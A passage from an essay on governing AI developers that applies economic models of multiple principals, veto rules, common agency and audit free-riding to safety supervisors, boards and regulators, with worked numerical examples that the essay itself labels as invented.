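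Their own answer borrows from rocket launches, where the launch director asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, without anyone having to win an argument. For AI, they propose a supervisor who works inside the developer and can stop a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The supervisor could also take milder steps before a stop (a question, a warning, an order), which work because everyone knows what comes next. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have some stake in the answer.

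The third question is about timing. A supervisor who learns about a danger after the release has much less power than one who learns about it before, even if the contract gives them the same rights. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. They concede that a review's length doesn't determine its quality, but they worry that a company will start on the next model while serious questions about the last one are still open.

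### One objector, a majority or everybody

An example with invented figures shows how much the halting rule matters. Three principals each assess a new model. Each correctly flags a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and wrongly flags a safe one with probability 0.1, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who can halt a release | Dangerous models that get out | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
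| A single principal, with no others | 40% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 6.4% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| All three together | 78.4% | 0.1% |

If any one of the three principals can halt the release, a dangerous model gets out only when all three miss the danger, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. Under the majority and unanimity rules, the three act as a collective principal, and a dangerous model gets out more often. If all three must agree to halt, it gets out almost twice as often as it would with one principal acting alone, even though the two added principals are competent and honest.

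The any-one rule also halts more than a quarter of the safe models. If 5 per cent of models are dangerous, then out of a thousand models the any-one rule releases about 14 fewer dangerous ones than majority voting does, but needlessly halts about 231 more safe ones. That is about 16 needless halts for each dangerous release prevented, so the any-one rule is better than majority voting if a dangerous release costs more than about 16 times as much as a needless halt. If a needless halt costs $100 million, a dangerous release would have to cost more than $1.6 billion. A pandemic would easily cost more than that, but a chatbot that occasionally insults customers probably would not.

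The ratio is so high because the two rules differ only when exactly one principal objects, and a lone objection is weak evidence, since the other two have looked at the model and seen nothing wrong. In the example, a lone objection raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 5 per cent to only about 5.9 per cent.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the general condition. Let *D* be the cost of a dangerous release, *H* the cost of a needless halt and *n* the number of principals. With the probabilities above, giving each principal a veto is the best rule if

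(0.05 × *D*) / (0.95 × *H*) ≥ (0.1 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.4)ⁿ⁻¹

The ratio is 16 with three principals and rises to 81 with five, because a lone objector then has four colleagues who saw nothing wrong instead of two. Each extra veto is therefore harder to justify than the one before, since it must prevent a worse kind of accident.

The opposite mistake is to add people without changing the approval rule. Suppose a release needs two approvals from a committee of three, and the company enlarges the committee to five but still requires only two. The share of dangerous models that are released rises from 35.2 to 66.3 per cent, because management can now seek those two approvals from five people instead of three. Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should rise by less than the number of new members.

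Their analysis is limited because they assume that the members all want the same thing and differ only in their judgement, and that the rule does not affect how carefully each member judges. Also, the vetoes here are over a release, whereas a veto over changes to management's instructions can widen managers' freedom, as it did for the UN weapons inspectors.

### When everyone reads the same briefing

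The figures in the table, like the case for spare overseers, assume that judgements are independent. Suppose instead that management writes a briefing on each model and all three principals believe it. The briefing reveals the danger in 60 per cent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm about 10 per cent of safe ones. Whether the rule is any one, two or all three, 40 per cent of dangerous models are released and 10 per cent of safe ones are held back, the same as with a single principal.

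In a middle case, the principals rely on the briefing for half the models and investigate the other half independently. The any-one rule then lets out 23.2 per cent of dangerous models, which is much lower than 40 per cent but still far above 6.4 per cent.

A real briefing could easily be worse than this, since the people who write it want to release the model. Tirole distinguishes *formal control*, the right to decide, from *real control*, which belongs to whoever gets their way in practice. Boards and shareholders have formal control over many decisions that managers really make, because managers have the information. Like the investors' director who hadn't read the test report, a board that knows only that management wants to go ahead has to judge by the average release, so it will approve every model or refuse every model. Suppose a safe release is worth $100 million to everyone and a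 dangerous one costs $1 billion. If 5 per cent of models are dangerous, the average release is worth $45 million, so the board should approve them all, including the dangerous ones. If a dangerous release costs $10 billion instead, the board should refuse them all.

Tirole's remedy is a monitor who gathers separate information and whose interests are close enough to the other principals' that they trust the monitor's advice. Such a monitor can help more than extra vetoes. For example, an overseer with a good testing team might catch 90 per cent of dangerous models and halt 10 per cent of safe ones. That overseer would do better than three ordinary principals with a veto each, unless a dangerous release is more than about 90 times as bad as a needless halt.

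The number of principals still matters. Three principals who each have separate information and a veto let through 6.4 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 40 per cent for one principal. But this improvement depends on the organisation's architecture, which Sah and Stiglitz (1986) describe in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* as how its decision-makers fit together, who gathers what information, and who passes what to whom.

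### Handing control to the tougher party

Principals can use their powers to sort good releases from bad ones, but those powers can also affect how carefully management works in the first place. *A Theory of Debt and Equity* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1994) uses this idea to explain why companies have both lenders and shareholders, although the two groups' interests conflict. Lenders can never get more than the agreed repayment, so they favour caution, while shareholders keep whatever is left over and are happier with risk. Managers usually prefer to answer to shareholders, because worried lenders want to sell assets and shrink the company.

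*Macroeconomic Shocks and Banking Regulation* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2012) gives a simple version of the argument. A manager decides whether to work hard, which makes good early results more likely. After the results come in, whoever is in control sees some news about the company's prospects and chooses between carrying on and cutting back. The manager wants to carry on and, in this version, doesn't respond to bonuses. From that point, carrying on is always the more profitable choice, so an owner who cares only about future profit will carry on even after bad results. The manager can foresee this and therefore has no reason to work hard.

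To motivate the manager, somebody has to cut back often enough after bad results. Suppose hard work costs the manager *ψ* and raises the chance of good results from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and that carrying on is worth *B* to the manager. If *x* is the probability of cutting back after bad results, the manager will work hard when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *x* × *B* ≥ *ψ*

For example, suppose hard work raises the chance of good results from 50 to 80 per cent and costs the manager the equivalent of $1 million, while carrying on is worth $10 million to the manager. Somebody then has to cut back after at least a third of bad results to make hard work worthwhile for the manager.

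Lenders will close a company when shareholders won't. Say a company owes its lenders $60 million. Closing it would raise $50 million for certain. Carrying on offers a 60 per cent chance of $100 million and a 40 per cent chance of nothing, which is worth $60 million on average. Carrying on is better overall, but the lenders would receive only $36 million of that average, so they prefer to close. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that shareholders should have control after good results and lenders after bad ones. Shareholders can keep control after bad results by putting in new money, but they will do so only if the prospects are decent, so the companies that close are the weakest ones.

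However, the lenders and shareholders in this example would together be $10 million better off if they agreed to carry on. If they can easily make that deal, the manager has no reason to fear the threat. Tirole acknowledged that the theory holds only if the bargaining works badly or managers have to give something up during it.

### A safety body that gains power after bad news

Bank regulation already works roughly like this. A bank's depositors are its lenders, but most are too small and too poorly informed to take charge when it gets into trouble, so a regulator acts for them. Tirole's *Western Prudential Regulation* describes minimum capital rules as a threat to the bank's managers that control will move away from the shareholders if the bank performs badly enough.

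The people whom a dangerous AI model might hurt are even more scattered than depositors. A safety body could act for them, with powers that grow when things go wrong. In ordinary times, it might read all the test results and publish its objections. If a model failed a safety test, for example by helping with biological weapons, management would need the body's consent to release it or train a larger one. After a serious incident, the body could withdraw the model from use. This would give managers who value their freedom a reason to find and fix problems early. The proposal extrapolates from Dewatripont and Tirole's work on finance, and it raises some difficulties that a bank regulator doesn't face.

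A safety body told to balance safety against the company's success would behave like an owner who forgives every failure. After each one, it would reason that the damage is done, the next model looks useful, and shutting things down now would help nobody. Dewatripont and Tirole give the bank regulator a narrower mission, protecting deposits. By the same logic, a safety body's mandate should focus mostly on harm and leave revenue to others, although limiting each principal to its own measure affects incentives in ways that need separate study.

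If the body blocks releases however well the tests go, it doesn't motivate managers either, because they gain nothing from better results. This is in some tension with the halting example, where vetoes protect people because they are always available. A developer could combine a standing veto over the few most dangerous steps with further powers that depend on results.

Serious incidents are too rare to be the only trigger for a transfer of power. Suppose, as before, that a real month of testing cuts the chance of an incident over the next year from 4 to 2 per cent. By the inequality, even managers who were certain to lose control after an incident would do the testing only if keeping control were worth at least 50 times the trouble of the testing. Failed tests and near misses happen more often and are better evidence about the managers' work. But while everybody can verify a bank's profit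 in the model, a developer's managers produce the test results themselves, and they might choose easier tests if bad results threatened their control. So either outsiders would have to run the tests, or missing and late results would have to trigger the same transfer.

Dewatripont and Tirole argue that bank managers should not suffer for a recession, because it isn't their fault. For AI, a comparable event might be a newly discovered trick that defeats every developer's safeguards at once. Punishing one company's managers for it would not make anyone more careful, but the models would still be dangerous and somebody should be able to withdraw them. A safety body can therefore protect people without punishing the managers, for instance by halting the models and leaving the managers' other decisions to them.

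Quietly relaxing the rules in response to bad luck would be a mistake. American regulators did this in the 1980s, when rising interest rates and then a recession hurt the savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans. The regulators let shareholders keep control with less of their own money at stake, and many associations gambled. A safety body would repeat that mistake, at about the worst possible time, if it eased its triggers because competition with rivals had intensified.

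### Safety teams modelled on independent agencies

A safety body can also sit inside the company. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed giving developers' safety teams the kind of protection Congress gave the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Federal Trade Commission (which enforces competition and consumer protection law). A president might want the central bank to stimulate the economy before every election. To keep presidents from making it do so, its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president needs a good reason to remove one, and the bank funds itself with interest from the government securities it holds, so it does not depend on Congress for a budget.

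Caputo compared this with OpenAI's arrangements in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to management and the board. The board could overrule management. But the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, the membership rotated every year, and nothing in the company's framework protected members from removal. So the board was supposed to check the chief executive using information from people the chief executive had picked, which repeats the problem of the shared briefing within a single company.

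Caputo's changes are fairly modest. The board would ratify the appointments, members would be protected against removal, and the company would give the work dedicated funding that did not depend on company growth. The safety teams would report directly to the board. Large companies already do something similar with their accounts and controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal auditors who assess a company's risk management and report directly to its board.

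Caputo accepts that protected teams would put obstacles in management's way and use resources that could go into useful products. A protected team can also be wrong, and it will be harder to replace when it is. Caputo regards these as the ordinary drawbacks of regulation, and thinks developers would need outside regulation as well.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the independence of one of the two model agencies. It struck down, by six votes to three, the rule that the president could remove Federal Trade Commissioners only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A ruling on the same day upheld the Federal Reserve's independence, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). These cases are about the president's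 constitutional powers, so they shouldn't prevent a company from promising protection to its own safety staff. But they make it harder to create an independent federal AI regulator, since a president could probably fire its heads for blocking a popular release.

### A veto without a staff

Management can easily defeat a safety body whose only power is a veto, without removing the veto. It can cut the body's budget, send it reports late or hire away its best people. In the halting example, an overseer who recognises 60 per cent of dangerous models lets the other 40 per cent through. If budget cuts reduce the recognition rate to 20 per cent, 80 per cent get through, even though the overseer's formal powers haven't changed.

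OpenAI's framework shows how this could happen. According to the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model and is also responsible for resourcing the framework. The advisers may have to oppose the same person who decides how much help they get. (OpenAI's board has a safety committee too, but a committee also needs people to do the testing.)

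The company can also capture the body that supervises it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books while Enron was paying it millions. American regulators let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. At NASA, by contrast, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. For AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues want all participating developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no developer pays its own supervisor. They would also make supervisors wait before taking a job with a developer.

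Even a well-funded supervisor may not act. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and somebody else to review those decisions. They admit that a supervisor will always depend on the developer for access and for some of the expertise needed to understand what it sees.

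The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would begin with a contract, because a company can sign one without waiting for a new law. But a developer facing a halt to years of work might withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could discourage this by refusing to deal with developers that have no supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this approach to bind only willing developers, and think that binding the rest will require licensing laws with penalties.

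## Do separate principals weaken the incentive to be safe?

A safety supervisor with a contract, a budget and a veto is still only one of several principals who pay or punish the company's managers. The supervisor can veto a dangerous release, but a veto can't make anyone look hard for problems in the months before. How hard managers look depends partly on *incentive strength*, which is how much they gain or lose when a measured result improves or worsens by one unit. Incentive strength often falls when several principals set rewards separately, but adding a principal for safety can still make the incentive to be safe much stronger than it was.

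### When acting separately does no harm

Bernheim and Whinston began by showing that separate principals together pay no more than necessary for whatever the agent ends up doing. Any principal can offset the others' offers in its own, and so replace the total offer with a new one. If there were a cheaper way to get the same behaviour, one of them would switch to it and keep the saving. They may still pay for the wrong behaviour, however.

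Bernheim and Whinston proved that separate principals do as well as united ones only when united principals could get the same outcome, at the same cost, whether or not they could watch the agent. This happens when the agent doesn't mind risk, doesn't care which action to take, or already prefers the action that the principals jointly want. In other cases, being unable to watch the agent leaves even united principals worse off, and acting separately generally increases the loss.

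Suppose four principals each get a quarter of the benefit of safety testing. Test results depend partly on luck, so managers want extra pay for accepting a bonus tied to them, and a stronger bonus requires more extra pay. Acting together, the principals would strengthen the bonus until one more step added as much extra pay as benefit, say $1 million of each, after subtracting the cost of the work itself from the benefit. Acting separately, a principal who weakens the bonus by one step loses only $250,000 of benefit but saves the whole $1 million in extra pay. All four have this incentive, so the bonus ends up weaker than any of them would have voted for. If managers didn't mind risk, they would want no extra pay, and no principal could save money by weakening the bonus.

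The argument assumes that managers can vary their effort gradually. If they can only run the full month of tests or skip it, and the full month is worth far more to the principals jointly, separate principals may still get it because there is no option to test slightly less.

It also matters that the effort is hidden. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, studied principals who can see exactly what the agent does. They proved that such principals can reach an action that is efficient for themselves and the agent together, even though each acts alone. (The principals don't necessarily do well out of it. When lobbies compete for government transfers in one application, the government ends up with all the gains.)

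### How each principal insures managers against the others

Avinash Dixit gave a formula for the loss in 1996, and the lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) derive a version of it. Managers put effort *x* into a task at a cost to themselves of ½*kx*², where *k* measures how costly effort is. The measured result equals *x* plus random noise with variance *v*. Managers receive *a*, the incentive strength, for every unit of the measured result. They choose *x* = *a*/*k*, the point at which a bit more effort would cost as much as it earns. Because the noise affects their pay, they also bear a cost of ½*rva*², where *r* is their aversion to risk.

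A single principal who gains *b* from each unit must pay managers enough to cover both costs. It therefore picks the *a* that maximises its benefit minus those costs, *ba*/*k* − *a*²/(2*k*) − ½*rva*², which gives

*a* = *b* / (1 + *r* × *k* × *v*)

With *n* principals, principal *i* gains *b*ᵢ from each unit and offers managers *a*ᵢ for it, while the others together offer *a* − *a*ᵢ. Principal *i* can capture the others' payments too, by offering a lower salary, because managers will stay as long as the whole package is good enough. So it behaves like a single principal who gains *b*ᵢ + *a* − *a*ᵢ from each unit, and it wants the total incentive to be

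*a* = (*b*ᵢ + *a* − *a*ᵢ) / (1 + *r* × *k* × *v*), which rearranges to *a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ − *r* × *k* × *v* × *a*

Adding this up over all *n* principals, and writing *b* for their joint benefit, gives

*a* = *b* − *n* × *r* × *k* × *v* × *a*, so *a* = *b* / (1 + *n* × *r* × *k* × *v*)

The deduction of *r* × *k* × *v* × *a* is a kind of insurance. Each principal weakens the total incentive so that managers carry less risk and accept a lower salary. With *n* separate principals, this deduction happens *n* times instead of once. Even a principal who gains nothing from the task makes it, so the incentive that principal offers is negative, meaning it pays managers more when the result is bad.

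Companies can do something similar without meaning to reward carelessness. They might reimburse an executive for a regulator's fine, or lower the year's revenue target after a regulator delays a release.

### Speed and safety in figures

In this example, which uses invented figures, managers work on two tasks, speed and safety. A unit of speed is worth 10 to investors, and a unit of safety is worth 10 to the public. Risk aversion and the cost of effort both equal 1. The noise is 0.25 for speed, because revenue and release dates are easy to measure, and 2 for safety. Effort costs are separable, so working harder on one task doesn't make the other more tiring. The joint gain is the benefit from both tasks minus the managers' costs of effort and risk.

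| Who sets the incentives | Speed incentive | Safety incentive | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investor alone | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| One principal who values both tasks | 8 | 3.33 | 56.7 |
| An investor and a safety principal, separately | 6.67 | 2 | 52.9 |
| Two investors and a safety principal, separately | 5.71 | 1.43 | 48.0 |
| An investor and a safety principal, each rewarding only its own measure | 8 | 3.33 | 56.7 |

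When a safety principal joins the investor, managers' net incentive for safety rises from 0 to 2 per unit. The safety principal pays them 6 per unit, but the investor deducts 4. The investor does this to save on salary. The safety measure is so noisy that an incentive of 6 would make managers' pay depend heavily on luck, and they will accept a lower salary if the investor removes most of that risk.

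Splitting the investor in two adds another insurer but no new interests, since both halves want what the whole investor wanted. Both incentives therefore fall. Adding a principal helps when it represents a neglected interest, but hurts when it only splits up interests that are already represented.

Replacing one principal who values both tasks with two separate principals cuts the incentive for speed by a sixth and the incentive for safety, which is harder to measure, by two-fifths. When the measures are very noisy, the incentive is almost inversely proportional to the number of principals.

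If the investors split into four, making five principals in all, the joint gain falls to just under 40, slightly less than with an investor alone. But the safety incentive would still be 0.91, compared with 0 without a safety principal, so the developer would do more safety work. Somebody who cares mainly about catastrophic risk might happily accept that trade-off.

How much this matters depends on how risk-averse managers are. If their risk aversion were 0.1 instead of 1, moving from one principal to two would cut the safety incentive only from 8.33 to 7.14. A founder with several billion dollars might not worry much about a noisy bonus, but a head of testing with a mortgage probably would.

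Extra principals can also offset the weaker incentive by improving measurement. In the formula, *n* and *v* appear only multiplied together, so doubling the number of principals weakens an incentive as much as doubling the noise does. The lecture notes show that two independent measures of the same task are better than one, even if nobody cares about the second measure for its own sake. In the example, adding a second safety test that is as good as the first and has independent errors halves the noise from 2 to 1. Two separate principals using both tests would give managers a safety incentive of 3.33, the same as one principal with a single test. A regulator with its own testing laboratory could therefore join without weakening the incentive, provided it does the testing itself.

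### Keeping each principal to its own measure

In the last row of the table, the investor may reward only speed and the safety principal may reward only safety. Neither can now insure managers against bad results on the other's task, so the safety incentive returns to 3.33 and the speed incentive returns to 8. If two investors both rewarded speed under this rule, only the speed incentive would fall, to 6.67.

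A rule of this kind seems hard to enforce. According to *Incentives for Effort*, it's difficult in practice, especially in politics, to compartmentalize information or restrict how principals reward a shared agent. A company could forbid bonuses that mention safety scores, but its investors could still be generous to an executive after a bad year. Decisions may be easier to separate than pay. For example, OpenAI has a rule that directors should consider only the mission when they decide on safety.

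Bernheim and Whinston considered two other remedies. One is an overseer who rewards and charges the principals according to results but doesn't deal with the agent. The other is an intermediary who takes offers from all the principals and then makes a single offer to the agent. For example, an investor and a regulator could both pay a body that sets all of the executives' bonuses. In theory, using an intermediary achieves the same result as uniting the principals, as long as the intermediary doesn't mind risk and the principals can't go around it. Side payments among principals don't help if each can still deal with the agent directly. Ruling out direct dealings is a demanding condition for AI, because regulators would have to give up their power to fine the company and investors would have to give up their influence over pay.

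*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a less drastic scheme that monitors one task only in certain circumstances. For example, good revenue might trigger a safety audit, and managers would get a large bonus only if they did well on both, which would give them a reason to treat speed and safety as tasks that pay off together. Some principals would need to control only the tasks they had assigned. The scheme works only if managers' dislike of risk falls quickly enough as they get richer.

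### When speed and safety compete for effort

The argument so far assumes that working on speed doesn't make safety work harder. In reality, the same engineers might have to choose between shipping a product and testing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when tasks compete for effort, a strong reward for the one that is easier to measure can draw effort away from the other. Tirole expected a stakeholder company to pay flat salaries for the same reason.

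Suppose the managers' cost of effort is ½(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₁*x*₂), where *x*₁ is speed work and *x*₂ is safety work, so that doing more of either makes the other harder. Everything else stays as before. Managers then do extra safety work only if the safety incentive is more than half the speed incentive. In the table, a negative number means they do less safety work than they would with no incentives.

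| Who sets the incentives | Speed incentive | Safety incentive | Extra safety work | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investor alone | 8.28 | −0.34 | −5.98 | −3.4 |
| One principal who values both tasks | 5.52 | 3.10 | 0.46 | 28.7 |
| An investor and a safety principal, separately | 4.29 | 1.79 | −0.48 | 25.7 |
| The same two, each rewarding only its own measure | 8.42 | 4.00 | −0.28 | 22.5 |

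An investor alone now does real harm, because rewarding speed pulls people off safety work they would otherwise have done. Adding a safety principal undoes most of that harm. But limiting each principal to its own measure no longer reproduces what one principal would choose. The two bid against each other for the managers' attention, so both incentives are stronger than under a single principal who values both tasks, yet managers do less safety work. This bidding is so wasteful that the joint gain is lower than when the principals interfere with each other's incentives. So a strong safety bonus isn't good evidence of safety work unless one also knows how strong the speed bonus is.

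Competition for attention may be more useful when both principals want something worthwhile. In *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, Carrasco (2010) studied a firm that carries out two public projects and privately knows how efficient it is. A regulator wants low costs on both, but the more cost-cutting it demands, the more an efficient firm can profit by posing as an inefficient one. To limit that profit, a single regulator accepts higher costs than would otherwise be ideal.

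When each project has its own regulator and one regulator demands more cost-cutting, the firm eases off on the other project, so its total effort rises by less than the demand. The efficient firm's extra profit depends on total effort, so it also rises by less, and the regulator gives up less by being demanding. Both regulators reason this way. Building on work that the economist David Martimort published in 1996, Carrasco found that the firm faces stronger incentives, achieves lower costs on both projects, invests more beforehand in its own abilities and keeps more profit.

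This is the opposite of Dixit's result. In Dixit's model, incentives weaken because principals insure managers against luck. Luck plays no role in Carrasco's model, and each regulator pays only according to the costs of its own project. A similar case in AI might be a biology regulator and a cybersecurity regulator that both want the same testing team's time. Each might push harder than a joint regulator would, and the company would do more testing of both kinds.

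If work on one task makes the other easier, the effect probably reverses. Martimort and Stole (2001), in *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria*, modelled two retailers that buy from one manufacturer. The retailers' contracts tended to soften competition between them when supplying one made it cheaper to supply the other, and to sharpen it when supplying one made it more expensive to supply the other. Tools that find faults in a model might speed up its development as well as make it safer. The investor and the safety regulator could then each be tempted to let the other pay for the tools.

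Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving competing tasks to different people. A developer could tie its sales staff's pay closely to results and pay its testers a flat salary. But someone at the top still has to divide money and computing power between the two groups, and that person faces both tasks at once.

### Regulators who move in turn

These principals all set their terms at the same time. In *Noncooperative Regulation of a Nonlocalized Externality* (Baron, 1985), one principal moves first. The paper's example is acid rain in the United States. Cutting emissions from power companies in the Midwest raises costs for electricity customers there, while people in the Northeast get the cleaner air. The Environmental Protection Agency represents the Northeast, and a public utility commission, which sets electricity prices, represents the customers. The power company knows more than either of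 them about how well its methods of reducing pollution work. The agency moves first and the commission responds, and Baron compares the result with what the two would do if they cooperated.

The order matters because a price regulator usually has to let the company cover its costs. Suppose a filter would bring the Northeast $100 million in benefits but add $150 million to Midwestern electricity bills (the figures are invented). The two regulators would reject it if they decided together. An environmental regulator that ignores the bills would require it, and the price regulator would then have little choice but to raise prices. In this example, separate regulation produces too much of the neglected good instead of too little. An AI safety regulator that set its testing requirements before investors set their budgets might have a similar advantage, at least if investors couldn't move their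 money to another developer.

The second regulator can also weaken the first one's incentives. Coggins and Smith (1991), in *Environmental Control and Emission Allowance Trading*, studied the American market in sulphur dioxide permits and found that price regulation and environmental regulation of the same companies combine in surprising ways. In a hypothetical case, a power company that cuts its emissions can sell its spare permits, but the price regulator makes it hand all the proceeds to customers. The company then has no financial reason to cut its emissions.

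Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, modelled two regulators who move in turn. They get a less efficient outcome than a single regulator would, and leave the firm less profit from its private information. Martimort argues that governments accept this kind of interference because their ability to commit themselves is limited. That would matter for a developer that expects forgiveness after every failed test. Two regulators may find it harder than one to excuse a failure by making a new deal, because each must be persuaded.

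Carrasco cites a related argument by Laffont and Tirole that managers of a regulated private company have weaker incentives because they answer to both shareholders and regulators. But private ownership also protects the managers' investments from a government that might otherwise take the proceeds. Nationalising an AI developer would remove shareholders as principals, but also remove this protection.

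### When two biased principals beat one

A single principal who cares properly about everything does best in most of these models. But real principals have biases, and a company may have to choose between one biased boss and two. Costa, Ferreira and Moreira (2005), in *Biased managers, organizational design, and incentive provision*, compared ordinary hierarchies with *matrix structures*, in which employees report to two bosses, such as the heads of marketing and finance. Hierarchies give stronger but less balanced incentives than matrix structures. They found that hierarchies are better when the bosses' biases are small and matrix structures are better when the biases are large.

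In the earlier example with separable tasks, a single boss who values speed at its full 10 but safety at only 6 sets a safety incentive of 2, the same as an investor and a safety principal acting separately. The single boss also sets a stronger incentive for speed, so the joint gain is higher than with two principals unless the boss values safety at less than about 5.2. The case for adding a safety principal therefore depends on how much the present principals undervalue safety. If they count about two-thirds of the harm a model might do, persuading them to count a little more may be better than adding another principal, but if they count only a tenth, a separate safety principal is clearly better.

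A supervisor's bias can also offset a bad performance measure. Delfgaauw and Souverijn found that evaluation by a biased supervisor distorts an employee's effort in the same way as a bonus based on the wrong measure. Combining the two can reduce the distortion, though it doesn't always remove it. A developer that pays its executives for revenue might therefore want their evaluator to care more about safety than most people do.

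Biased principals can do more damage when they want opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to release a model. *Damned If You Do and Damned If You Don’t* (Dutta, Levine and Modica, 2017) analyses two groups that want one agent to do different things. Each group can put effort into rewarding or punishing the agent, but gets only a noisy signal of what the agent did. The more evenly matched the groups are, the more effort they make. When both compete seriously, their efforts become unpredictable, and the agent sometimes does what the weaker group wants.

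Incentives in this contest don't weaken as they do in Dixit's model. If each group can do no worse than exclude the agent from its benefits, the agent still gains from belonging to both. But if both groups can punish the agent severely while losing little themselves, the agent never gains from joining both. For AI, this suggests that capable people might refuse to run a company whose investors would ruin them for delaying a model and whose regulators would ruin them for releasing it.

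### What the models leave out

These models describe ordinary work better than rare disasters. In Dixit's model, luck follows a bell curve and pay rises steadily with results. Suppose instead that the principals see only whether an incident follows a month of testing, and that the testing cuts the chance of one from 4 to 2 per cent, as before. If a month of testing counts as one unit of safety, the noise is about 73 instead of 2. One principal who values safety would then set an incentive of about 0.14, and two separate principals would set about 0.07. The second principal halves the incentive, but an incentive of 0.14 is already so weak that halving it hardly matters.

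The managers in these models also care about safety only as far as somebody pays them to. Suppose they instead privately valued each unit of safety at 3. In the example with separable tasks, they would do 3 units of safety work with an investor alone, 5 with a separate investor and safety principal, and 6.33 with one principal who values both. Adding principals doesn't dilute this private motivation, because it isn't subject to luck that the principals would have reason to insure the managers against.

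A board might therefore do well to choose managers who care more about safety than it does. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, studied a manager who divides resources between profit, which the company can measure well, and social impact, which it can't. A large bonus for profit makes the manager respond to good business opportunities, but it also draws resources away from impact. Adding a bonus for impact tends to raise measured impact more than actual impact. They found that it can be best to appoint a manager biased towards impact and give them a large bonus for profit, and that companies with worse measures of impact should hire managers who care about it more, up to the point where the bias does more harm than good.

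If this is right, large profit bonuses don't prove that a company's safety mission is fake, though a company whose managers cared only about money might pay the same bonuses. A manager can also be biased towards another goal that is hard to measure. Chaigneau and colleagues mention Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as leaders whom people see as putting technological ambition ahead of shareholder value. An AI developer's founder might care more about building the most capable model than about profit or safety.

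Finally, the models include only one company, but frontier developers have rivals. Adding principals to one developer doesn't change what anyone pays the managers of another. A race could also double the value of speed to the first company's investors, from 10 to 20. In the example where the tasks compete for effort, with a separate investor and safety principal, this raises the speed incentive from 4.29 to 11.43 and lowers the safety incentive from 1.79 to 1.43. Managers would then do 5.71 units less safety work than they would with no incentives at all, compared with 0.48 units less before the race.

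## Do several overseers watch more closely or leave it to each other?

The incentive models assume that somebody measures safety. That work takes time and money, because somebody has to hire testers, read logs and sit through hearings. If several principals all benefit from the result, each may hope that another will do the work. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, analysed this problem for two legislative committees that oversee one government agency, and adds that the model, with some changes, also fits several regulators overseeing one firm.

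### One audit, two readers

Suppose two public agencies both want an AI developer to repair a dangerous flaw in a model as quickly as possible. The time this takes depends on how difficult the repair is and how hard management works on it. Management knows both, but the agencies see only how long the repair takes. If it takes six months, they can't tell whether the problem was hard or management put in little effort.

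In Gailmard's model, events happen in this order:

1. Management learns how difficult the repair is.
2. Each agency decides, without waiting for the other, whether to pay for an audit of the difficulty. An audit succeeds with some probability, and both agencies see whatever it finds.
3. Each agency sets its own rewards and penalties for the speed of the repair.
4. Management decides how hard to work.

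An audit is valuable because management can pretend that an easy repair is hard. If the agencies know the difficulty, they can ask for the right amount of effort, and Gailmard shows that two separate principals can then do as well as a single one. If they don't know, they settle for less effort, to avoid overpaying a management that has an easy job. Let *b* be the joint benefit of a little more effort and *h* the concession that one uninformed principal makes. In the simplest case, management works until a little more effort would cost it

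*b* when the agencies know the difficulty,

*b* − *h* when a single principal doesn't know it, and

*b* − 2*h* when two separate principals don't know it.

Each principal makes the concession separately, much as each principal in Dixit's model insures managers against bad luck. Separate principals would therefore gain more from an audit than a single principal would, but they are worse at buying audits.

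Suppose knowing the difficulty is worth $10 million to each agency, and an audit costs $12 million and always succeeds (all figures here are invented). The audit is worth buying, since it is worth $20 million to the two agencies together. But neither will pay $12 million alone for something worth $10 million to it, so the repair goes unaudited.

A cheaper audit raises a different problem. Each agency would buy a $6 million audit if it were certain the other would not. The best outcome is for one to buy it and the other to read the result, but they may not agree on who pays, and each may then gamble that the other will buy it. In equilibrium, where neither agency gains by changing its probability of auditing, each audits 40 per cent of the time and nobody audits 36 per cent of the time. A single agency with the same $10 million at stake would always audit. With five such agencies, there is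 a 53 per cent chance that nobody audits.

Gailmard sets this confusion aside by assuming that the principals reach the best outcome they can when they decide separately. Even under that assumption, they often buy too few audits.

### How a better test can lead to less testing

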